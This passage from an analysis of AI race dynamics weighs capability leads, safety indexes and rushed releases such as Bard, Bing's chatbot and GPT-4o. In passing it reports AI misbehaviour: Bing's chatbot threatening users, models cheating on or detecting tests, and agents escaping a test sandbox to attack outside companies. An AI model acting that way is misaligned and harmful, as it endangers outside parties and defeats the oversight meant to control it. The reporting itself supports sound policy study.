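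These conditions do not always work, even in aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in September 2020 that pressure to compete with a new Airbus model had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Unlike the Uber and Cruise findings, the committee's report names a rival as part of the cause. The committee also criticised the FAA for leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Regulators around the world grounded the model after the second crash, and Boeing had to change it before American airlines could fly it again.

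Frontier developers resemble Boeing more than the airlines in this respect, because they run most of the safety tests on their own models and the United States does not certify models before release. They also have reputations to protect and can face lawsuits, which gives them some of the airlines' incentives to take care. But airlines make millions of flights a year, so a decline in safety soon shows up in the accident record, even though accidents are rare. There may be no series of smaller accidents to learn from before the kind of catastrophe that race models describe.

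## Measurements across developers: leads, rivals and safety scores

Race models predict that developers take less care when the leader's advantage is small, and also when there are more developers. AI has no accident record like that of the airlines, but researchers regularly measure how capable each developer's models are, and a few groups grade the developers on safety. These measurements allow a rough check of both predictions.

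### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single capability score for each language model. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, held the highest score for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead in February 2024, and first place has changed hands 17 times since then. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

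These figures exaggerate how often developers overtake each other, because a company often replaces its own model at the top. In the scores Epoch AI published in July 2026, new models raised the record on six dates between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and the end of June 2026. OpenAI set five of these records, and Google set the other and held it for 23 days. Anthropic would have set a record on 5 February 2026 if OpenAI had not released a model with a slightly higher score the same day. Small revisions to the scores can change who holds a lead this narrow. Another edition of Epoch AI's scores also puts Google on top for two weeks in February and March.

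Faster progress explains part of the turnover. The top score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, which Epoch AI links to the rise of reasoning models. Even a company without rivals would replace its best model more often at that pace.

The gap between the first and second developer has become very small. At the end of June 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's 161.0, with a margin of error more than 11 points wide around each score. On a different index, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first place on 9 September.

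### How many rivals are close behind

In 2023 no other developer had a model that matched GPT-4. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta were within 7 points of the top, and Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and xAI were between 8 and 12.5 points behind. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart, differ by about 8 points. Depending on the cutoff, there are two, four or nine frontier developers, more than in 2023 by any of these counts.

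The followers as a group are not catching up. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. The average was three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

It is less clear how much a company loses when a rival overtakes it. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) analyses paid requests made through OpenRouter, which gives customers access to more than 400 models. Seventy percent of its users bought from at least two providers, so they can switch easily. But OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of worldwide use and probably attracts an unusually large share of software developers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) argues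 that large American companies keep many customers even when a rival's model is equally good, because they bundle AI with other products and have contracts and computing capacity that newcomers lack.

Investors seem to have expected a new rival to hurt companies behind the leaders most. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, in July 2026, shares in Z.ai's parent, Zhipu AI, fell by 35 percent within days and shares in MiniMax by 17 percent. Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5 and 2 percent. Taboga warns that other news moved the markets in the same week, so these numbers don't measure the effect of the release. If the pattern is real, though, companies that are already behind face the most pressure.

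### Whether releases cluster

If developers rush out models in response to one another, their release dates should bunch together. Some do, as when OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 5 February 2026, and Google and Alibaba both did on 19 May. With so many releases, however, some are bound to fall on the same day by chance.

According to Epoch AI's list of release dates, OpenAI and Anthropic each released models on nine dates between August 2025 and June 2026. Three of Anthropic's nine fell within a week of an OpenAI release, about as many as would be expected if the dates were unrelated. Two fell on the same day as an OpenAI release, whereas chance alone would usually produce none. One of those two OpenAI releases was a free open-weight model, so it was unlikely to be a direct response to Anthropic's paid one. This is slight evidence that the companies consider each other when choosing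 launch days, but it is not evidence that one company's release brings another's forward by weeks.

Release dates can also depend on governments. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after a preview limited to "trusted partners" because the American government wanted time to assess the model.

Taboga writes that American companies responded to Kimi K3 by releasing products quickly, and to DeepSeek's R1 partly by releasing open-weight models of their own. OpenAI released its open-weight model more than six months after R1, which suggests a change of strategy rather than a rushed launch. Even a rushed launch would not show that OpenAI had shortened its tests.

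### How reviewers grade safety

The broadest comparison of developers' safety work is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Up to 3 June 2026, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a 35-question survey that five of them answered. The staff sorted this evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing.

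Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert graded only some areas and decided how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

Anthropic scored highest in the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, with 2.66 points (a C+), and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33 (an F). The seven companies that also appeared in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) averaged 1.40 points in July 2025 and 1.47 a year later. Six of their scores rose, while xAI's fell by almost half.

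OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek all received lower letter grades in the July 2026 edition than in the December 2025 edition, and only Meta received a higher one. Some of these changes may mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The July edition also added indicators for safety incidents and military use, which could lower a company's grade even if its conduct had not changed.

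The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers started, scores developers from 0 to 100 on how much they publish about matters such as their training data, tests and known faults. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies, so the fall is not entirely due to companies becoming more secretive.

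### Leads and scores side by side

| Date | Top of the capability index | Transparency, average out of 100 | Safety, average for the same seven companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GPT-4 unmatched | 37 | No score yet |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 overtaken three months earlier | 58 | No score yet |
| July 2025 | OpenAI and xAI level at 147.1 | No new edition | 1.40 |
| Early December 2025 | Google 153.4, OpenAI 150.5 | 40 | Letter grades only, from C+ to D |
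| Early July 2026 | OpenAI 161.3, Anthropic 161.0 | No new edition | 1.47 |

Average transparency rose when GPT-4 lost its long lead, according to the only index that covers that period. This does not fit the prediction that a smaller lead reduces safety. The average fell later, when the gap at the top was already small and more companies were close behind, which fits the prediction about the number of developers better than the one about the lead. The evidence for both conclusions is weak because it consists of three scores from an index that changed its questions.

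The safety grades cannot be used to test the effect of the lead, because none come from a period with a clear leader. The first edition appeared in December 2024, after GPT-4's lead had ended, and in the three later editions the gap between first and second was always within the margin of error.

The effect of more developers is also hard to see. The average score for all graded companies fell from 1.40 in July 2025 to 1.27 in July 2026, but only because the index added Alibaba and Mistral, which scored poorly. Most of the companies already in the index improved, whereas most race models predict that each company takes less care as rivals join. The additions could still increase the danger even if no other company changes its behaviour, because in Polborn's model the least careful developer endangers everyone.

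### Whether those behind are less careful

Comparing companies with each other gives more variation than comparing them over time. The next table shows how many points each company's best model was behind the top of the capability index, alongside its safety score. For 2026 it counts only models released by 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

| Company | Points behind, July 2025 | Points behind, June 2026 | Safety score, July 2025 | Safety score, July 2026 |
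|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.9 | 6.2 | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | – | 6.7 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | – | 8.1 | – | 0.87 |
| Z.ai | – | 10.6 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 4.9 | 11.6 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| xAI | 0 | 12.4 | 1.23 | 0.65 |

In 2026 the two rankings are almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One would expect this if developers that are behind take more risk, as the weakest teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with private information.

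The pattern was much weaker a year earlier, with a rank correlation of about 0.2 among the five companies that had both figures for July 2025. xAI was level with OpenAI on capability but fourth on safety, while Anthropic was fourth on capability but first on safety.

Following each company over time is a fairer test, because its country and much of its culture stay the same. Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and xAI all fell further behind between the two dates, but only xAI's safety score dropped, and xAI had also declined to answer the survey, which it had not done before. If falling behind made companies careless, all three scores should have dropped. Anthropic rose from fourth place to second, and its safety score barely changed. The close match in 2026 therefore arose largely because Anthropic, which already had the highest safety score, moved up in capability while xAI fell back.

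Anthropic's steady score suggests that lasting differences between companies matter more than their position in the race. Several other explanations are possible:

- **Country.** The three Chinese companies all scored below 1. The Future of Life Institute notes that they publish no safety framework and largely leave safety to their government's rules. But xAI is American and Mistral is French, and they received failing grades too. Among the five American companies alone, safety still roughly follows capability.
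- **Size.** Alibaba is a large conglomerate and Z.ai a much smaller specialist, yet their scores are almost equal. Anthropic outscored Google, which has far more money.
- **Open models.** Companies that let users download and modify their models tend to score low. Asked about its last place, Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.
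- **Success.** The direction of cause may be the reverse of the one in the models. A company with a leading product can attract customers and investors, and so afford more safety staff and better documentation.

Regulation may also explain why most scores rose. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Rules that apply to all competitors can raise standards even while the race continues, so rising scores do not show that rivalry was harmless.

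### Disclosure and care

A company's grade largely reflects how much it publishes, although all of these comparisons treat it as a measure of how much care the company takes. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work. It does not grade companies on how much they invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

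Some of the index's indicators have little to do with care as the race models define it. The index considers whether a company answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A developer could reject that statement and still test its models thoroughly.

One of the six areas, "current harms", depends less on documents, because four of its nine indicators are benchmark tests of the models' behaviour. Z.ai and Alibaba both received a C- there and Meta received a D-, although Meta scored higher overall. For risk assessment, which depends on what companies report about their own tests, the same two Chinese companies received an F. Their low overall scores are therefore partly due to missing documentation. Even so, the companies with the most capable models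 generally did best on current harms too, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, so disclosure does not fully explain the scores. A more capable model may also do better on safety benchmarks simply because it understands the questions better.

Whether companies keep their promises may be a more direct measure of care, but the promises themselves can change. The institute judged in its December 2025 edition that companies often did not keep them, as the title of the announcement indicates (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and some now made a pause conditional on what competitors do. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the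 erosion of a voluntary system before governments have created a durable replacement.

This retreat has the clearest connection with rivals of anything in the index, because some of the companies cite competitors in the new conditions. It also exposes a weakness in measuring compliance, since a company can't break a promise it has withdrawn. Its record of keeping promises may therefore improve as its commitments get weaker.

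## Releases and testing time: the documented cases

Individual releases provide more detailed evidence than safety scores, because journalists have sometimes seen internal documents or spoken to the staff who did the testing. A release counts as racing only if the evidence shows that the developer was under pressure from a rival, took less care than it otherwise would have, and did so because of that pressure. Companies usually deny that they took less care, though they seldom deny having rivals.

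### Google's "code red" and Bard

Google had working chatbots before ChatGPT but did not release them widely. It announced Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three people cited in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. It offered a later chatbot, LaMDA, to only a small number of people. This history shows how Google behaved when no competitor had a popular chatbot on the market.

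Less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a council of senior Google executives met to discuss the company's AI plans, and chief executive Sundar Pichai declared a "code red". He also called in Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019. According to a January 2023 New York Times report, reprinted in Deccan Herald, Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year.

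In an internal presentation, Google listed accuracy and safety as priorities for a search engine with chatbot features, but it set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous and false content rather than prevent it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reports that Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing potential harms. Employees at Meta were also circulating memos that asked for faster approvals at their company.

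The most specific evidence of a lower standard comes from a December 2022 meeting. Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, told its members that compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. Google scored products on their readiness for the public. Engineers still had to reach 100 percent on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85 percent, instead of 99, might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports the meeting. It reprints a Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and 18 current and former employees.

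Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 as an "experimental" service (Fortune, 2023). One employee who tried it wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Another wrote a plea not to launch it, which nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed. In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. According to the New York Times' sources, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

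Gennai disputes this account. She told the New York Times that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She also said she had added risks to their document. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders made the decision and approved only a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

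Even so, this is the best-documented case of racing by a frontier developer. Google had kept similar chatbots from the public for years but changed course within weeks of a rival's success. Its own manager linked the lower thresholds to the pace of releases. Its chief lawyer, Kent Walker, told executives to fast-track AI projects because Pichai was pushing hard for them.

Rivalry explains only part of the weakening of ethics work at Google. The company pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, long before ChatGPT was released. Google may also have been too cautious in that earlier period. A former employee told Bloomberg that engineers could hardly get access to the company's most advanced models, and a former product manager welcomed some effects of the code red. If they are right, the public may have gained from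 the change, but Google still took less care because of a competitor.

### Bing's chatbot and the trials in India

Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023, about six weeks before Google released Bard. Within days, testers reported that it had threatened them. The chatbot also told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, replied that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

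Users had complained about similar replies months earlier. On 23 November 2022, a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing and that the company had tested the feature in India. A Bloomberg report carried by The Star (2023) says Microsoft worked for months to tune out hostile answers dating back to that November.

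Microsoft said at the time that Sydney ran on earlier models, which would make the complaints a poorer guide to the product it launched in February. A New Yorker investigation of April 2026 has since weakened that defence. According to the summary in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 itself on Bing users in India in 2022. Microsoft had a joint safety board with OpenAI to review such releases but did not wait for its clearance. The company first denied that the trial used GPT-4 and later confirmed that it did. It is unclear whether the user who complained in November was talking to GPT-4 or to an older model.

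OpenAI also warned Microsoft early in 2023 to slow down the integration of its AI technology into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. This evidence is unusual because the model's supplier was urging more caution than the company selling it.

Microsoft's managers argued that they needed the public to find the remaining faults. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told Wired that the company had done a lot of work on safety first, but that "you have to align it in the world and not in some simulation" (the interview was reposted by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre). *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Yusuf Mehdi, a marketing vice president,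 made the same case to Axios. The argument has some merit, because thousands of users try things that a small team would not think of. Microsoft also limited the first release and soon capped the length of conversations. But the argument works best for faults that nobody has seen yet, and users had already reported this one.

The pressure on Microsoft is well documented, and it came from both a rival and a partner. Microsoft wanted to take search business from Google. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal also attributed some of the hurry to executives' misgivings about when Microsoft's partner, OpenAI, launched ChatGPT.

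The evidence that this pressure made Microsoft less careful is weaker. Nadella had decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and told every product team to adopt it. In October, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups. Both decisions came before ChatGPT's release. In the best-known document in the case, an email, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about problems the company could fix later, and that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term. He sent it in March 2023, a month after Bing's chatbot launched, so it cannot have influenced that release, though it does show an attitude at the company.

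Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said that six years of work on AI ethics had let the company move "nimbly and thoughtfully". She said that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics after Microsoft laid off the rest of the team in March.

### One week for GPT-4o

In 2023, OpenAI and other developers promised the White House that they would test new models rigorously. OpenAI then wrote a safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to check models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the framework. The Sun Journal, reprinting a Washington Post investigation, reports that testers had to fit these evaluations into one week to meet a date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before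 the tests began.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Washington Post that he had realized in April that testing time would be short. He and company leaders agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the advisory group that it would have little time to review the results. He said that one week had been enough to complete the tests, but called it "not the best way to do it". OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners.

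Other testing of GPT-4o lasted much longer than a week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside specialists, speaking a total of 45 languages, tested versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. The testing continued after the launch partly because OpenAI had held back some features. The one-week figure is therefore accurate for the catastrophic-risk tests but misleading for the safety work as a whole.

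The evidence that OpenAI took less care is good, because its own representative admitted that testing time was squeezed. Two former employees described a wider pattern. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and William Saunders said safety work was rushed to meet shipping dates.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI chose GPT-4o's launch date because of a rival, unlike the V-22 Osprey's deadline, which came from funding. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Wall Street Journal reported that September that executives had wanted to launch before Google. Competition with Google probably explains the date, which is why testing lasted only a week. But the report relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not confirmed the motive.

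### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a much broader change at OpenAI. Testers had six months to test GPT-4 but now had only days for new models, sometimes less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarises the report and quotes a current tester who called the practice "reckless". Some researchers said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as the creation of biological weapons. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarises the report similarly.

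OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, and pointed to its automated tests and its testing of near-final versions of a model. Both can save time without making the testing less careful. Automated tests can run thousands of questions through a model overnight, a job that would take human experts weeks. Testers can start on a near-final version before the model is finished, although they may miss faults that the last changes introduce.

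GPT-4 also received less testing than the six months suggest. The Financial Times (2023) reported that the outside experts each spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model, spread over several months. A tester who works full time for one week today may therefore put in as many hours as any of those experts did. A longer period still helps, because testers have time to follow up on surprising results and the developer has time to fix what they find.

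If the New Yorker's account is right, Microsoft was already using GPT-4 to answer people in India during the model's six months of testing, either while the review was under way or before it had begun. Any comparison that treats GPT-4 as the standard of careful release should include that trial.

The change fits the prediction that a smaller lead means less safety. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, no other developer had a comparable model, and by April 2025 several were close behind. But by then OpenAI was also releasing models far more often, so each one differed less from the last and needed fewer entirely new tests. A fair comparison would need a list of the tests OpenAI ran on each model and the problems it fixed as a result. Without that list, the claim about biological weapons is the most worrying part of the report, because dropping such a test reduces care no matter how fast the remaining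 tests run.

Testers outside the companies described similar conditions in July 2026. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection to a model, with a limit on how many requests they could send, which made large tests impossible in the time available.

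Axios also gives reasons other than haste for the lack of testing time. Bigger tests use more computing power and cost more, and models increasingly cheat on tests or recognise that they are being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, said that outside testers have to keep a company's goodwill because it gives them access voluntarily, and that this leads to short testing periods. A company with no rivals could also give testers little time. The testers who said their time had been cut were anonymous and did not name the companies, so no company could respond.

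### Late and missing system cards

Outsiders can verify a missing system card more easily than a shortened test. On 25 March 2025, Google publicly released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a system card. It published the card about three weeks later, and critics complained that it contained little detail. To explain the initial omission, Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

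Google had used the same word for Bard. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided in 2022 that the public might forgive flawed new products if the company called them "experiments". The label can be accurate when a product is released to only a few users, which limits the damage if something goes wrong. But anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro within days, so the label no longer meant that access was limited.

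xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a system card, and published one about six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission in public. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, responded that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Nobody outside could check this until the card appeared. The critics worked for competitors, and OpenAI had itself published the system card for GPT-4o almost three months after launch.

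Neither the Google nor the xAI case shows that a developer tested less. A company can finish its tests and publish the results late, because writing them up takes staff time and nothing forces it to hurry. Late publication still matters because outsiders lose the chance to object before millions of people use the model.

The evidence that competition with rivals led to the missing system cards is also weak in both cases. There is no public message in which a manager at either company cites a competitor as the reason for leaving out a card, although competition was intense in 2025 and xAI was level with OpenAI at the top of Epoch AI's capability index in the month it released Grok 4. xAI had also published no system card with its previous model, Grok 3, so habit may be the better explanation in its case.

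### OpenAI's own "code red"

Three years after ChatGPT alarmed Google, Google's Gemini 3 caused similar alarm at OpenAI. Google released the model on 18 November 2025, and it took first place on several widely followed tests. In early December, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff and postponed work on advertising and other products so that more people could improve ChatGPT.

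OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, which ended Google's 23 days at the top of Epoch AI's index. News reports claimed OpenAI had brought the date forward. Its executives said the model had been in development for many months and that the alarm was not the reason for its release.

OpenAI's code red is some of the clearest evidence in the record of pressure from a rival, but there is no comparable evidence that OpenAI took less care. It published safety results for GPT-5.2 on the day of the release, and the projects that Altman is known to have postponed were commercial ones. OpenAI could therefore have moved staff from work such as advertising without taking any from safety. In Google's case, reporters also obtained documents showing the lower thresholds and the dispute over the reviewers' recommendation, but no such documents have emerged about OpenAI's code red.

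### Quick releases in 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days later. It scored higher than Kimi K3 and moved to the top of Artificial Analysis's index. Taboga notes that some commentators think American companies hold back finished models and release them when a competitor advances. The order of these releases is consistent with that view, but Taboga found no public evidence for it.

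Anthropic had limited reason to panic, because Kimi K3 ranked third on the index when it came out, behind Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If Anthropic did hold Claude Opus 5 in reserve, it could also have finished the tests weeks before the release. Releasing it within days of a rival's model would then suggest good preparation rather than haste. Settling this would require the dates when Anthropic started and finished testing.

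OpenAI's attempt on a Millennium Prize problem, prompted by the rumours about Anthropic, is a clearer example of competitive pressure. Hindustan Times reports that people inside OpenAI saw the result as a victory in a commercial race. The model was internal, so OpenAI had no release to rush or launch tests to shorten. An experiment with an unreleased model can still be dangerous if the barriers around it are weak, but nothing published about this one indicates that OpenAI relaxed them.

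### The cases compared

| Case | Pressure from a rival | Less care | Rival as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, March 2023 | Strong evidence | Strong evidence, disputed by Google | Strong evidence |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Strong evidence | Some evidence: launched despite earlier complaints | Mixed: the plan was older than ChatGPT |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Some evidence | Strong evidence for one set of tests, though OpenAI denies cutting corners | Some evidence, from unnamed sources |
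| OpenAI's shorter tests, April 2025 | General competition | Testers' accounts, disputed by OpenAI | Plausible, but automation may explain part |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | General competition | Late disclosure | No direct evidence |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | General competition | Late disclosure | No direct evidence |
| OpenAI's "code red", December 2025 | Strong evidence | No evidence | Not applicable |
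| Outside testers' access, July 2026 | General competition | Anonymous accounts | Several other explanations |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Possible | No evidence | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's mathematics experiment, September 2026 | Strong evidence | No evidence | Not applicable |

Only Bard has strong evidence in every column, and GPT-4o comes second. In both cases, people who had worked on the safety reviews talked to reporters, so the later cases may differ because less was leaked rather than because the developers behaved differently. Bard, the clearest case, came from a company that was behind, as race models with private information predict. But OpenAI was not behind when it launched GPT-4o, and there are no leaks of the same quality about the developers furthest behind.

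### Harm that followed

The early chatbots did embarrassing things but little known damage to the public. *With the right prompts Google's Bard can easily jump its guardrails* (Prakash, 2023) reports that in April 2023 a research group got Bard to produce misinformation on 8 out of 10 topics. This was a test, with no known victims. The largest measurable loss was Google's own. A factual error about a telescope in Bard's first demonstration cost Google's parent company about $100 billion in market value, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For better or worse, this story was not written by a computer*. Bing's chatbot upset some users before Microsoft restricted it.

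The most serious allegation concerns GPT-4o. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him and that OpenAI rushed the model's safety testing to launch before Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The week of testing that OpenAI's staff complained about was for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so more time for it would not obviously have revealed how the model behaves towards a distressed teenager over many months. To connect his death with the race, the family would have to show both that the chatbot contributed to it and that OpenAI cut short work that could have revealed this behaviour.

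None of these releases has led to a catastrophe of the kind in the race models. This is only weak evidence that the testing was adequate, because skipping a test for a dangerous ability usually causes no harm if the AI system lacks that ability.

The clearest damage to an outside party came during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators agree that OpenAI lost control of several groups of its agents for weeks. Anthropic then disclosed that its own test agents had attacked outside companies after it and a testing partner accidentally left an internet connection open. Both companies were hurrying towards public offerings at the time, but that does not establish that either weakened a barrier to keep up with a rival.

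Longer testing just before release would not have prevented these attacks, because they happened while the companies were still evaluating the models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the most important barrier and that a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, the time between finishing a model and launching it will become less and less useful as a measure of how much care a developer takes.

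## What developers' policies and staff say about rivals

In most of the documented releases, outsiders can see that a system card was late or a test was short, but not why managers allowed it. Racing is defined by comparing what a company does with what it would do if its rivals behaved differently. Written policies can help with that comparison, because several companies have stated in advance how a rival's conduct would change their own. Executives, employees and outside experts have also described the competitive pressure, though most had interests of their own.

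### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared AGI development would end in "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

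In race-model terms, this is a promise of low enmity towards a careful rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that doesn't mind who wins has no reason to give up any safety. Keeping the promise would also remove a competitor just when a close race is most dangerous. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it meant to compete hard until then. The charter also commits it to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it believed advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

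The promise is missing from *Our principles*, the statement Altman (2026) published that April. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman did not expressly withdraw the promise, and the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. He wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This describes a wait shared with other developers, but Altman did not say what would trigger it.

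### Clauses that follow a rival down

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for models that reach "High" or "Critical" capability in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on "marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. The section covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a model with such capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", on these conditions:

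- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer has done.
- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) summarised OpenAI's clause as meaning that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause also requires that the rival's safeguards be weaker than OpenAI's and that the overall risk not rise meaningfully.

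The promise to acknowledge a change is valuable as evidence because leaked documents have seldom established both that a developer lowered a safeguard and that a rival was the reason. If OpenAI ever used the clause and kept that promise, it would publicly confirm both.

The clause that reserves OpenAI's right to follow a careless rival may not last. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new safety requirements that slow the company's releases. So a developer that reserves this right may still choose to slow down.

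Other companies also measure their risks against competitors. In Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, examined the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, explicitly or implicitly. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, they were:

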